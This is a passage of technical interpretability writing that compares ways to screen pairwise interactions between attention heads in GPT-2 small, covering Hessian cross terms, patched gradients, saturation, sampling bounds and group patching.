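Two of the method's choices would cause problems if it were applied to components. It keeps only entries above a positive threshold, so it discards negative interactions. In GPT-2 small, that would remove all eight pairs of one S-Inhibition head and one head that pushes towards the wrong name. A screen for components should rank by absolute value. The method also builds larger sets from pairs, on the principle that every subset of an interacting group interacts too. That principle applies to the function as a whole and can fail for derivatives at one point. For $F = t_1t_2t_3$,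 all three cross terms are zero at the clean run, even though the three variables interact.

Saturation is the most serious risk. Using the Hessian only for detection, as *H-Sets* does, doesn't remove this risk, because a pair that falls below the threshold is never scored. In the earlier example of two patches that together draw a head's attention to a neglected word, the interaction was $+0.440$ but the clean cross term was 0.012, so a threshold of 0.05 would discard the pair. Patch-then-differentiate gives 0.099, which is still far below the actual interaction but high enough to keep the pair.

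Patched gradients are therefore better for screening pairs, and they also take less compute. For 1,024 heads, computing them and then jointly patching each of the top 2,000 pairs takes about 1% of the work of the full exact table. Each pair is best ranked by the larger of its two estimates in absolute value, because the estimate from one order can be close to zero when the other isn't. Hard switches can still make both estimates zero.

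Checking a random sample of the rejected pairs puts only a loose limit on how many large interactions were missed. If none of 500 sampled pairs has a large interaction, the 95% upper limit is about 0.6% of the rejected pairs, or about 3,100 of the 521,776.

Patching larger groups jointly could check more pairs per run. A group of 32 heads contains 496 pairs, and 1,056 such groups can cover every pair of 1,024 heads exactly once (an arrangement called an affine plane). One can then compare each group's true joint effect with the sum of its single effects and estimated interactions. A large gap means the estimates missed something, and splitting the group helps locate it. Patching every group once would add only 1,056 forward passes, though nobody seems to have tested this method. Three-way interactions could also produce a gap, and missed interactions of opposite sign could cancel within a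 group and leave none.
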